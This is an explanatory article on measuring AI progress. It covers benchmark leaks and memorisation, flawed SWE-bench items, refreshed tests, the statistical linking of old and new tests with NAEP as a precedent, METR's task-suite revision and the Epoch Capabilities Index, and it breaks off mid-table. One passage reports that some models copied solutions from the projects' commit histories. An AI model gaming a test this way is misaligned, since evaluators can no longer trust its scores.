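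By late 2026 the evidence of leaks had become more direct. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 coding tasks from an existing benchmark. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. Part of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder.

The same study compared Kimi-K3.1-Pro with its predecessor, Kimi-K3, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, counting the tasks on which each model stated a rule that appeared only in the hidden tests. While working normally, the newer version did so on 9 of 63 tasks and the older one on 1. When the researchers instead asked each model to list its instructions and supplied the opening of its reasoning, the counts were 34 and 6 of 66 tasks. In one of these trials, the task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without naming any vocal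 ranges, yet the newer version listed all four ranges that the hidden tests check. That example is not conclusive alone, because textbooks give standard ranges for each voice. If the newer of two versions has learned more of the hidden rules, some of its lead on the test does not reflect greater capability.

Leaks also affect base models, the raw models that developers later train into assistants. The researchers gave four of them a test question and let them keep writing past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, word for word and with their answers. This covered 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first of the four to last.

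That correction goes too far as an estimate of ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. The published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 97% of the OpenBookQA questions it did not recite, against 98.6% of the whole test. It may have seen some of those questions too, so its true average probably lies between the two figures. That range includes the scores of the other three models, so the order of the four is unknown.

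Leaked test questions do not always raise a score much. Anthropic found that most question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts, appeared in its training text. It changed 100 questions to have different answers but about the same difficulty, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two rival models all scored higher on the changed questions than on the originals, so memorisation probably added little to their scores. For MMMU-Pro, another image test with leaked material, Anthropic could not write enough equivalent questions and left the score out.

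### Faulty items and the SWE-bench Verified case

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report and a copy of the program, then runs hidden tests on the model's fix. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier set and kept 500. The best score rose quickly at first, but only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the test caused the slowdown.

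OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. About a third of the audited problems had tests that required details the description didn't specify. One problem called for a tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One of these problems described a single bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

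These percentages imply that about 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score 83.6%, so the best score of 80.9% was already close to that limit. Progress in coding would have appeared to stall on the chart because few sound problems were left to solve.

OpenAI also found signs of leaks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included the detail that a required parameter was added in a later release of the software. In further probes, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reproduced original fixes or exact wording from some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same.

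Two months later Anthropic reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6. A score of 93.9% is about 470 problems, so Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have recalled the missing details or guessed them from each project's conventions. To check for recall, Anthropic used an automated auditor to compare every model's fixes with the original ones, then removed the suspicious problems. At the auditor's reference setting, this reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points on any of three SWE-bench tests. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the test no longer reflect real skill therefore seems too strong. It is fairly safe to rank Mythos Preview above Opus 4.6, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

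A few faulty items distort gains much more near the top of the scale than in the middle. Suppose 4 items in a 100-item test reject every correct answer. A rise from 90 to 95 items solved is a gain of 0.75 log-odds units when scored out of 100, but 1.85 when scored out of the 96 sound items. For a rise from 50 to 60, the gain changes only from 0.41 to 0.43.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which draws harder tasks from a wider set of projects. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated review judged 200 tasks broken and human engineers judged 249 broken, about 30% of the benchmark. Some of these tasks had tests that were too strict, as before, while others had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix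 could pass, which raises scores. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

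Reading every test item by hand to find flaws is slow, but statistics can narrow the search. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on the assumption that models with high overall scores should do better on each item. It flags items that strong models fail and weak ones pass. Experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged items.

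Earlier reviewers had already found faults in GSM8K (the same test as GSM8k), and Truong and colleagues count 88 invalid questions among the 997 they analysed. A revision of the test moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second-highest. (Stanford HAI gives the share of invalid GSM8K questions as 42%. That figure probably comes from the 50 most suspicious questions, since 42 out of 50 is 84%.)

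The method assumes that the whole test measures one ability, but Truong and colleagues show that the correlations can turn negative when items draw on different abilities. The method might therefore remove sound items from a benchmark that has a few long coding tasks among many short questions, because a coding specialist passes those tasks while stronger generalists fail them.

### Secret items and fresh items

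Keeping test items private is one defence against leaks. Zhang and colleagues withheld their arithmetic problems and promised to publish them in June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. But to test a commercial model, they had to send the problems to the company that runs it. They held back a few extra problems, never given to any model, in case the company kept the others.

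Outsiders can't check private items for faults either. OpenAI found the flaws in both SWE-bench tests by reading the problems and their hidden tests, which it couldn't have done if another company had kept them private. A private test therefore needs its own auditors, and readers have to trust those auditors to rely on the results.

Another defence is to keep adding new items. LiveCodeBench collects recent problems from programming contests and records their dates, so that testers can use only problems published after a version's training ended. MathArena does the same with mathematics contests. New problems start out clean, but each month's set is a different test. Suppose an older version scores 60% on the March problems and a newer one scores 60% on the September problems. If the September problems are harder by 0.4 log-odds units, the newer version would have scored 69% on the March problems,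 but a chart of the raw scores would show no progress.

Cheap automated refreshing doesn't remove this problem. In *MMBench-Live*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild a test of image understanding, producing 5,900 new questions in one to two hours for about $30. Across six models, average scores on the old and new tests had a correlation of 0.89, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that results remain comparable. But with only six models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.99. A correlation also doesn't reflect shifts that affect all models equally, such as every model scoring ten points lower on the new test. When Liu and colleagues compared scores on separate skills, the correlation fell to 0.52.

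Their results show that whether a new version appears better or worse than its predecessor can depend on which AI helped prepare the test. On the new test, Qwen2.5-VL scored 83.1% and its successor, Qwen3-VL, scored 80.4%. The researchers then built a second edition, using Qwen models instead of OpenAI's to plan the questions and collect the images. On that edition, Qwen3-VL scored 82.5% and Qwen2.5-VL scored 80.0%.

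Testers can avoid the difficulty by running every available version on each month's items, so that all scores from one month come from the same test. When older versions are no longer available, testers need some way to link scores across months, as they do when one test replaces another.

### When the versions have different purposes

Giving every version the same test shows whether newer versions are better at the tested task. A company that uses AI to repair Python programs can test each new version on the same repairs to see whether it would do that work better, whatever else the developer designed it for. But the test can mislead anyone who treats it as a measure of overall progress. When Anthropic shifted some of its effort from competition mathematics to business tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a chart of competition scores could only show changes in the area that received less attention.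 If a developer stops training for a task altogether, scores on it can level off or even fall while the system improves at the tasks its users now care about.

A flat line can have several causes, and a tester can often tell them apart. If the test is saturated, models from all developers score near the top, and harder items of the same kind separate them again. If items are faulty, models from different developers fail on the same ones, and careful reading can reveal the defects, as it did with SWE-bench Verified. If one developer has changed its priorities, rivals that still train for the task keep improving on the same items, while the developer's own versions improve on tests of the new work. Leaked items can hide a change in priorities, since a version that has memorized the answers may keep its score after its skill has declined.

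A fixed test also misses work that earlier versions could not attempt. A set of short questions written for chat models includes no tasks that take several hours, so being able to do such tasks does not raise a later version's score.

A series of scores may also end because the developer stops publishing them. The table in Anthropic's April 2026 report has no SWE-bench Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 because OpenAI had stopped publishing one. To extend OpenAI's series, someone else would have to run GPT-5.4 on the test and rerun the older versions under the same conditions.

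## Replacing a test and linking the old scores to the new

When a test saturates, leaks or turns out to be faulty, the people who run it usually replace it, and by then many older AI versions are no longer available to take the new one. Continuing the same chart with the new scores is like switching a weather record from Fahrenheit to Celsius without a note, so that a warm day of 30 degrees looks like a frost. An exact formula converts temperatures, but an analyst has to estimate the conversion between tests from data, and its reliability depends on how alike the two tests are.

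### Four grades of linking

Educational testers have replaced tests for decades and have names for the different kinds of conversion. Linn (1993), in *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments*, distinguished five kinds of linking by what each requires of the tests and which comparisons it supports, a year after similar work by Robert Mislevy. The US National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) reduces them to four:

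| Grade | What the two tests must share | What the linked score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Blueprint, difficulty, reliability, conditions and purpose | Using either score in place of the other |
| Calibration | Framework, though length and difficulty may differ | Comparison on one scale, with unequal margins of error |
| Projection | Test takers who took both | Predicting one score from the other |
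| Moderation | Neither content nor test takers | Very general comparisons |

Only equating makes scores interchangeable, and it works only if both tests measure the same construct. Linear equating adjusts one test's scores until they have the same mean and spread as the other's, and equipercentile equating matches scores that fall at the same percentile. Either method will produce a conversion table for any two tests, even a chat test and a long coding test, so a table doesn't show that the scores are interchangeable.

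A stricter check is whether test takers would care which of the two tests they take. The National Research Council repeats the old advice that someone who expects to do badly should choose the less reliable test, because it gives a better chance of a lucky score. A model that solves half the items has a standard error of 8 points on a 40-item test and 2.5 points on a 400-item test of equal difficulty. A developer with a weak model should therefore prefer the short test, so the two are not equated even if their averages match.

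Calibration covers most cases in which testers keep a test's subject but change its length or difficulty. It usually relies on item response theory, which requires items that all assess the same material and a large, representative group of test takers, and AI evaluations often lack both.

Projection uses regression and does not assume that the tests measure the same thing. Its predictions vary less than real scores. When Virginia changed its school tests in 1997, the old and new 8th-grade mathematics tests had a correlation of 0.81, so projected scores would vary only 81% as much as actual ones. If an analyst projects old scores for retired AI versions onto a new test, the projected gaps between those versions will therefore tend to be too small. Projecting from the new test to the old one also gives a different regression line.

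Moderation links two tests by matching their score distributions or by having judges decide which scores correspond. Setting both the best chat score of 2023 and the best coding-agent score of 2026 to 100 on a chart is a crude form of moderation.

### Shared test takers and shared items

To estimate a link, the analyst needs something the two tests have in common. One option is to give both tests to the same test takers. Pupils get tired, and the first test may give away answers to the second. A model that starts each run afresh has neither problem, so this design suits AI better than schools, provided that the tester can still run the model and the provider has not changed it between tests.

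The other option is to put some of the same items in both tests. An analyst can then use the shared items to compare a new version with a retired one, whose results were saved. This works only if the shared items are as hard in the new test as they were in the old one. In schools, testers can also split a large group of students at random and give each half a different test. That design has no good counterpart here because a single version of an AI system has no equivalent group to split.

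With shared test takers, the simplest link is a straight line:

g(new) = α + β g(old)

Here g is a transformation of the score, such as the log-odds. The logistic curve shows what the two constants mean. If both tests measure the same ability θ, a version's log-odds are a₀(θ − b₀) on the old test and a₁(θ − b₁) on the new one, where each b is a difficulty and each a is a slope. Solving the first expression for θ and putting it into the second gives

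log-odds on new = a₁(b₀ − b₁) + (a₁/a₀) × log-odds on old

So α mostly reflects the difference in difficulty, and β is the ratio of the slopes. (The result is exact only if all the items in a test have the same difficulty and slope.)

Suppose three versions score 70%, 80% and 90% on the old test, and the new test is harder by one log-odds unit with the same slope. Then α is −1, β is 1, and the versions score 46%, 60% and 77% on the new test. A fourth version, released after the old test closed, scores 85% on the new one. Its log-odds of 1.73 become 2.73 on the old scale, which is equivalent to a score of 94%. The chart can then continue from 90% to 94%, whereas plotting the raw scores would have shown a fall from 90% to 85%.

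An error in α creates a false jump in the chart where the tests change. An error in β is worse for estimating the rate of progress, because β multiplies every gap between versions. If β is 1.2, progress looks 20% faster on the new test even though no model has changed.

### The reading scores of 1986

The standard example of the risk in changing a test comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of US pupils since 1969. In 1986 its reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell so sharply from 1984 that NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, called the data "unbelievable". Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that 13-year-olds showed no such fall, results in other subjects looked normal, and test publishers and state officials had not seen a similar drop. NAEP's staff asked whether the explosion of the space shuttle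 Challenger, on one of the test days, had upset the pupils.

Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. The remaining explanation was that NAEP had changed the test, but they could not estimate the effect of the changes from their data because both the pupils and the test differed between the two years.

*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a panel of experts reached a firmer conclusion. The panel noted that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more background questions, which may have hurt the weaker ones most. It also suspected that the 1984 scores were too high. New graduation requirements may have led weak pupils to drop out, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds who stayed. One member, the Harvard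 reading specialist Jeanne Chall, instead thought the fall was real and partly blamed the move away from phonics.

To find out, NAEP ran a bridge study in 1988, giving the 1984 and 1986 tests to samples of pupils. Suppose that scores had fallen by 10 points between 1984 and 1986, and that in 1988 pupils scored 8 points lower on the 1986 test than on the 1984 one. Because the second comparison uses pupils from the same year, the 8 points come from the test, and the real fall was only 2 points. This assumes that the changes to the test affected pupils equally in both years.

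The actual analysis found that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988, as Rothman (1990) reported in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. Most of the apparent fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Officials still did not fully understand the results and again left the 1986 scores out of the trend. Chall was therefore right that reading had declined somewhat, though by much less than the published scores would have suggested.

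The National Research Council describes a number of very small effects, none of which could have caused the problem alone. NAEP's *Context Effects*, a page of its technical documentation, attributes the problem to changes in the items around each question and in time pressure. NAEP now keeps items in blocks that always appear together and replaces only a few blocks after each round. When it can draw equivalent random samples of pupils, it prefers to link tests through those samples, because a link through shared items assumes that an item measures the same thing wherever it appears. AI benchmarks need the same caution, since an item moved to a new scaffold with a different token limit may change in difficulty even if its wording stays the same.

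Albert Beaton concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) describes this as a guiding rule for NAEP, but one it cannot fully follow because what schools teach keeps changing. NAEP has therefore run two programmes in parallel, one that changes with the curriculum and one that stays as close as possible to its original form.

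Keeping a test unchanged has drawbacks. Haertel (2016), who had chaired the 1988 panel, notes in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that the first mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included computation with a slide rule. He also reports that the two programmes' trends do not quite match in the years they both cover. A test of short chat questions, kept unchanged to preserve a trend in AI scores, could become just as dated much sooner.

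### METR's new task suite

METR faced the same choice in January 2026, when its suite for measuring time horizons no longer had enough long tasks. It went from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53. The updates changed the definition of 27 tasks, the estimated human time of 13, and both for another 13. The other 102 original tasks, which make up less than half of the new suite, stayed the same. The new suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest.

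METR published estimates on both suites for seven models, in minutes:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new suite gives the older models shorter time horizons and the newer models longer ones. GPT-5's time horizon is about 26 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4 on the old suite (138 against 5.4 minutes) and about 61 times on the new suite (214 against 3.5). The November 2023 GPT-4 looks 57% better than the March one on the old suite, but only 3% better on the new suite. Each estimate has a wide confidence interval. For GPT-5 on the new suite, it runs from 117 to 480 minutes.

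The estimated rate of progress rose as a result. Since 2023, the time horizon of frontier models had doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. METR describes this as 20% faster, but 20% is the drop in doubling time. The growth rate is about 26% higher, so a year of progress multiplies the time horizon by 6.9 on the new suite, compared with 4.6 on the old one. The two trends use slightly different sets of models, which may account for part of the gap.

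METR attributes the revisions mainly to the changed tasks and to random variation between runs. It had no rigid rule for choosing the new tasks, so it thinks they probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend. It still considers the new suite an improvement. The new estimates are more precise at the top, where the upper bound for Opus 4.5 is now 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times.

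The new doubling time lies inside the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR warns that this is not very reassuring. The interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Because the two suites share many tasks, their doubling times should be closer than the interval allows.

METR also reported that the trend since 2019 had not changed, with a doubling time of 196 days on either suite. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both trends use the old estimates for the three earliest models, so those points had to match.

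The seven pairs in the table show how a link would change those points. A straight line fitted to the base-2 logarithms of METR's rounded figures has a slope of about 1.26. It leaves horizons of about an hour unchanged, lengthens those above that and shortens those below. It would turn an old estimate of 30 seconds into about 9 seconds, and a lower starting point would make the trend steeper. But 30 seconds is far below the shortest horizon in the table, and nobody knows whether the line holds there, so METR had good reason not to convert the early estimates.

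The line can estimate missing scores within the range of the seven models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an estimate of 173 minutes on the old suite and none on the new one. The line predicts about 230 minutes on the new suite, with a 95% prediction interval from roughly 110 to 480. That may be precise enough to plot the model on a chart covering several years, but not to determine whether it was better than GPT-5.

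### Costa's test of the link

Costa fitted the same kind of line to seven systems in August 2026 and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If the slope were 1, every time horizon would change by the same factor on the new suite, and the doubling time would stay the same. The interval excludes 1, and a slope of 1.206 would by itself shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137, which is most of the drop to METR's 131.

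He also dropped each system in turn, and the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275. This check can miss a problem that involves two similar systems. In METR's table, both short horizons belong to versions of GPT-4, and no model falls between 8.5 and 56 minutes. Dropping one GPT-4 leaves the other to set the lower end of the line. Dropping both leaves five models, which give a slope of about 1.03, with an interval from about 0.6 to 1.5. The evidence for a steeper scale therefore depends heavily on the horizons the new suite gives two models from 2023, one of which METR had to run on its old platform.

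Costa used ordinary least squares, which treats the old scores as exact. Errors in the old scores tend to flatten the fitted line, so the true slope may be somewhat higher than his estimate. He recommends a model that allows for error in both the old and new scores.

### The slope depends on the scale

Costa's other example is the change from MMLU to the harder MMLU-Pro. Six systems had scores on both. He fitted the link on four scales, and the slope doubled from one end to the other. The right-hand column shows the slopes for the earlier made-up example, using two versions that score 70% and 90% on the old test and 46% and 77% on a new test that is harder by one log-odds unit:

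| Scale | Costa's slope, MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Probit | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Percentage points | 1.31 | 1.53 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.98 | 2.02 |

(The probit scale resembles log-odds but uses the normal curve.) In the example, the new test differs from the old one only in difficulty, yet on two of the scales the gap between the versions appears to have grown by half or doubled, because scores on the old test are closer to the ceiling. Costa's slopes follow the same pattern, so a difference in difficulty alone may explain most of what he found.

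Costa warns against concluding that log-odds is the right scale or that MMLU-Pro is simply a harder MMLU. The limited range of scores makes log-odds and probit natural choices but does not prove that either is correct. MMLU offers four answers to each question and MMLU-Pro up to ten, so a model that knows nothing would score about 25% on MMLU and about 10% on MMLU-Pro by guessing, and the line linking the scores must bend at the low end. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and demands more reasoning. A straight line with a slope of 1 shows that the scores of six systems moved together, but it can't show that the two tests measure the same construct.

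Because the choice of scale can change the answer this much, an analyst should choose the scale before seeing the result, and for a reason that does not depend on the result. Logarithms are the natural choice for time horizons because the claim at issue is about doublings.

### How many shared systems a link needs

A statistical test can fail to find a change in slope because there is none or because there are too few systems to see it. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a departure of a given size. For the METR link, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

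1. Costa's interval extends 0.185 on each side of the estimate. With seven systems, a 95% interval is 2.57 standard errors wide on each side, so the standard error of the slope is about 0.072.
2. The test reports a departure from 1 only if the estimated slope differs from 1 by at least 2.57 standard errors, or 0.185.
3. Estimates vary by chance, so a true departure of exactly 0.185 would pass that threshold only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the true departure has to be about 0.92 standard errors larger, which comes to (2.57 + 0.92) × 0.072 = 0.25.

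Costa's more exact calculation puts the smallest distortion that the comparisons can reliably detect at 0.252 for the METR link and 0.248 for MMLU, about 25% in both cases. If the true departure on METR's suites were the 0.206 that he observed, a study of this size would detect it 63% of the time. The corresponding chance for MMLU on the log-odds scale is 6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. The slope of 0.98 is therefore not very reassuring, since its interval also allows gaps between versions to be 21% smaller or 16% larger on the new test.

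Smaller distortions matter for forecasts. A slope of 1.1 shortens a doubling time from 165 days to 150. Over three years, a time horizon would grow by a factor of about 100 with the 165-day doubling time and about 158 with the 150-day one.

Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 31 shared systems for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link. He assumes that the new systems would scatter around the line as much as the old ones and cover a similar range of scores. Even METR, a careful evaluator, re-estimated only 14 models, and Liu and colleagues had only six shared models for their refreshed image test.

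### Designing an anchor panel

Costa's remedy is an anchor panel, a set of systems or items that testers choose in advance to connect the old test with the new one. The standard error of the slope shows how to choose the systems:

standard error ≈ σ / (s√n)

Here σ is the scatter of the systems around the line, s is the spread of their scores on the old test, and n is their number. Doubling the spread has the same effect as quadrupling the number of systems. If METR's anchors had been twice as spread out, about 10 would have been enough to detect a 10% departure, instead of 31. The horizons of the five newer models are so close together that the standard error of their slope is nearly twice that of all seven.

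A panel should include weak, mid-range and strong systems. Placing half at each end would give the most precise slope, but only systems in the middle can show whether the relationship between the two tests' scores is curved. Systems that score near 0% or 100% on either test add little.

The panel also needs systems from several developers and with different purposes. Suppose the old test has equal numbers of coding and conversation items, and 80% of the new test's items are about coding. A general version that solves half of each kind scores 50% on both tests. If all the anchors are like that, the analyst will conclude that the two tests are equally hard. A coding specialist that solves 73% of the coding items and 27% of the conversation items also scores 50% on the old test, but it scores 64% on the new one. The analyst would then mistake the 14-point difference, which comes from the new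 mix of items, for progress. If the panel included specialists, their scores would fall on a different line from those of the general systems, and the analyst would see that no single conversion suits both.

Links between school tests have failed in this way. The National Research Council describes a study that linked North Carolina's state mathematics test to NAEP. The link was accurate for the state as a whole, but the researchers had to adjust it by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. All seven models in METR's table come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the table cannot show whether the same link would work for Google's models or open models.

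Checking two groups separately takes about twice as many systems. With 31 in each group, an analyst would need more than 60, but METR had estimates for only 33 models on its old suite. For now, analysts can detect only large distortions with panels of realistic size.

Developers also retire models, which limits the choice further. Costa proposes a panel of open-weight models, which no company can withdraw and which testers could rerun whenever the test changes. None of the 35 open-weight systems in his audit had a METR time horizon when he collected the data. Because open models usually lag behind the best closed ones, the panel would also need some frontier models, tested on both suites before their developers retire them.

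Shared items have to stay secret. Suppose two tests have 50 items in common, and a new AI version can solve half of them without having seen them. If ten of them have leaked and it solves all ten, its score on the shared items rises to 60%, an error of 0.41 log-odds units. The analyst will overestimate the version's ability by that amount and therefore overestimate the difficulty of the new test's other items. Every later version will then appear 0.41 units more capable on the old scale than it is. NAEP published about half of its first mathematics questions and kept the rest unpublished so that it could use them again five years later.

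A link between two tests can become inaccurate even if the questions stay secret, because teaching can shift towards one of the tests. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests, which carried consequences for schools, than on NAEP. Developers have similar reasons to train for a prominent benchmark, and as they do, its link to an obscure one will become outdated. The analyst has to re-estimate the link with newer systems from time to time.

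The 1990 analysis of NAEP's reading anomaly recommended that new items count towards the trend only after NAEP had used them in two consecutive assessments. When NAEP updated its long-term programme in 2003–04, it ran the old and new procedures side by side, and the results differed by only a few points. An AI evaluator could similarly run every new AI version on both the old and new suites for several releases, and change the scaffold and the tasks at different times.

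Sometimes old and new scores can't be linked well enough to continue a trend line. The National Academies set out three options for NAEP when its content changes: keep the trend line if what the test measures has hardly changed, run two lines side by side for a few rounds if what the old and new tests measure is closely related, and start a new line if it is not. In 2005 NAEP started a new line for 12th-grade mathematics, where algebra had grown from 25% to 35% of the questions and number properties and operations had shrunk from 20% to 10%. It kept the line for the younger grades, where it judged the changes minimal. When a developer moves from chat to long coding jobs, the work changes far more than the 12th-grade test did, so a test of the new work should usually start a new trend line.

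## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Linking two benchmarks requires models that were tested on both, but few models have scores on both an early benchmark and a recent one. Ho and colleagues therefore linked 38 benchmarks in a single calculation that places every model and benchmark on one scale. An analyst can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks used to test them.

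The 1,324 scores from 179 models cover only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks under consistent conditions and took the other scores from outside sources. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they do little to connect the benchmarks. They also left out agents tuned for a single benchmark, such as the many built for SWE-bench Verified.

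The curve they fitted is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

This is the logistic curve of item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of an item. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope.

### How an overlapping model carries the comparison

Suppose an old model A was tested only on an easy benchmark, a new model C only on a hard one, and model B on both. Assume for now that both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and set the easy one's difficulty to 0.

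| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | no score |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | no score | 73% |

1. A's 50% on the easy benchmark means that its capability equals the difficulty, so A is at 0.
2. B's 88% corresponds to log-odds of 2, so B is at 2.
3. B's 27% on the hard benchmark corresponds to log-odds of −1, so that benchmark is one unit above B, at 3.
4. C's 73% corresponds to log-odds of 1, so C is one unit above the hard benchmark, at 4.

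C is therefore four units more capable than A. Testing either model on the other's benchmark would have given much less information about its capability, because the curve predicts that A would score about 5% on the hard benchmark and C about 98% on the easy one.

The result depends on B. If B's developer had built it for the kind of work in the hard benchmark, it might have scored 50% there. The benchmark's estimated difficulty would then be 2 and C's estimated capability 3, although C's score had not changed. Using many overlapping models averages out such errors, but only if the models aren't all specialised in the same kind of work.

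Four scores also can't determine the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the same scores would give it a difficulty of 2.5 and C a capability of 3. Each extra model that takes both benchmarks adds two scores and only one unknown, so more overlap makes it possible to estimate the slopes. The full calculation has 253 unknowns and about five scores for each. Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares routine then adjusts these numbers to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

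### Fixing the origin and the unit

As with single items, adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty, because the product α(C − D) stays the same. The results of two fits therefore can't be compared without a convention for the origin and unit. Ho and colleagues fix the origin by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, to 0, and the unit by setting its slope to 1. On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Using other benchmarks as the reference changed the estimates very little.

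### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a public version of this method, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index included 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the original paper and employs two of its authors, but Epoch AI says the index is its own independent product.

In November 2026 Epoch AI kept the index's curve but began fitting it with a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of one best value. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the procedure as it stood at the start of December. The computer draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, favoring sets that predict the observed scores well. An AI model's published score is its average over these draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Because each draw includes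 every AI model, an analyst can also count how often one comes out ahead of another, which is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap.

Real scores scatter around the curve, and the model describes the scatter with a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. If μ is the score that the curve predicts and s is the benchmark's noise level, the standard deviation is

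2s√(μ(1 − μ))

When s is 0.1, scores scatter by 10 percentage points around a prediction of 50%, by 6 points around 90% and by 2 points around 99%. A beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first changes scores of 0 to 0.001 and scores of 1 to 0.999.

After the fit, Epoch AI rescales every draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models therefore have no error bars, and the uncertainty in their scores becomes part of the intervals around the other models, which show positions relative to these two.

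The methodology page illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). WeirdML tests models on unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

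ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty sharply and soon saturates. WeirdML separates them less sharply but remains useful over a much wider range.

Scores near the ends of the curve give little information, even on a steep benchmark. With s at 0.1, an ARC-AGI score of 50% places a model on the scale with a standard error of about 1.9 points, compared with about 4.4 for a score of 95%. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, though it also keeps the other scores of models that qualify. The earlier rule, which appears in Epoch AI's *FAQ*, required only four scores of any size.

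### Why an old model's score changes

Epoch AI refits everything each time it adds scores, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. In the example with three models, if a rerun raised B's score on the hard benchmark from 27% to 38%, the benchmark's difficulty would fall from 3 to 2.5 and C's capability from 4 to 3.5.

The size of such revisions is visible when the paper's 2025 estimates are stretched so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fall at 130 and 150. One unit in the paper then equals about 24 index points. The right-hand column gives the values that Epoch AI published from its data of 1 September 2026, before the Bayesian fit:

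| Model | 2025 paper, rescaled | Index, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 120.2 | 119.5 |
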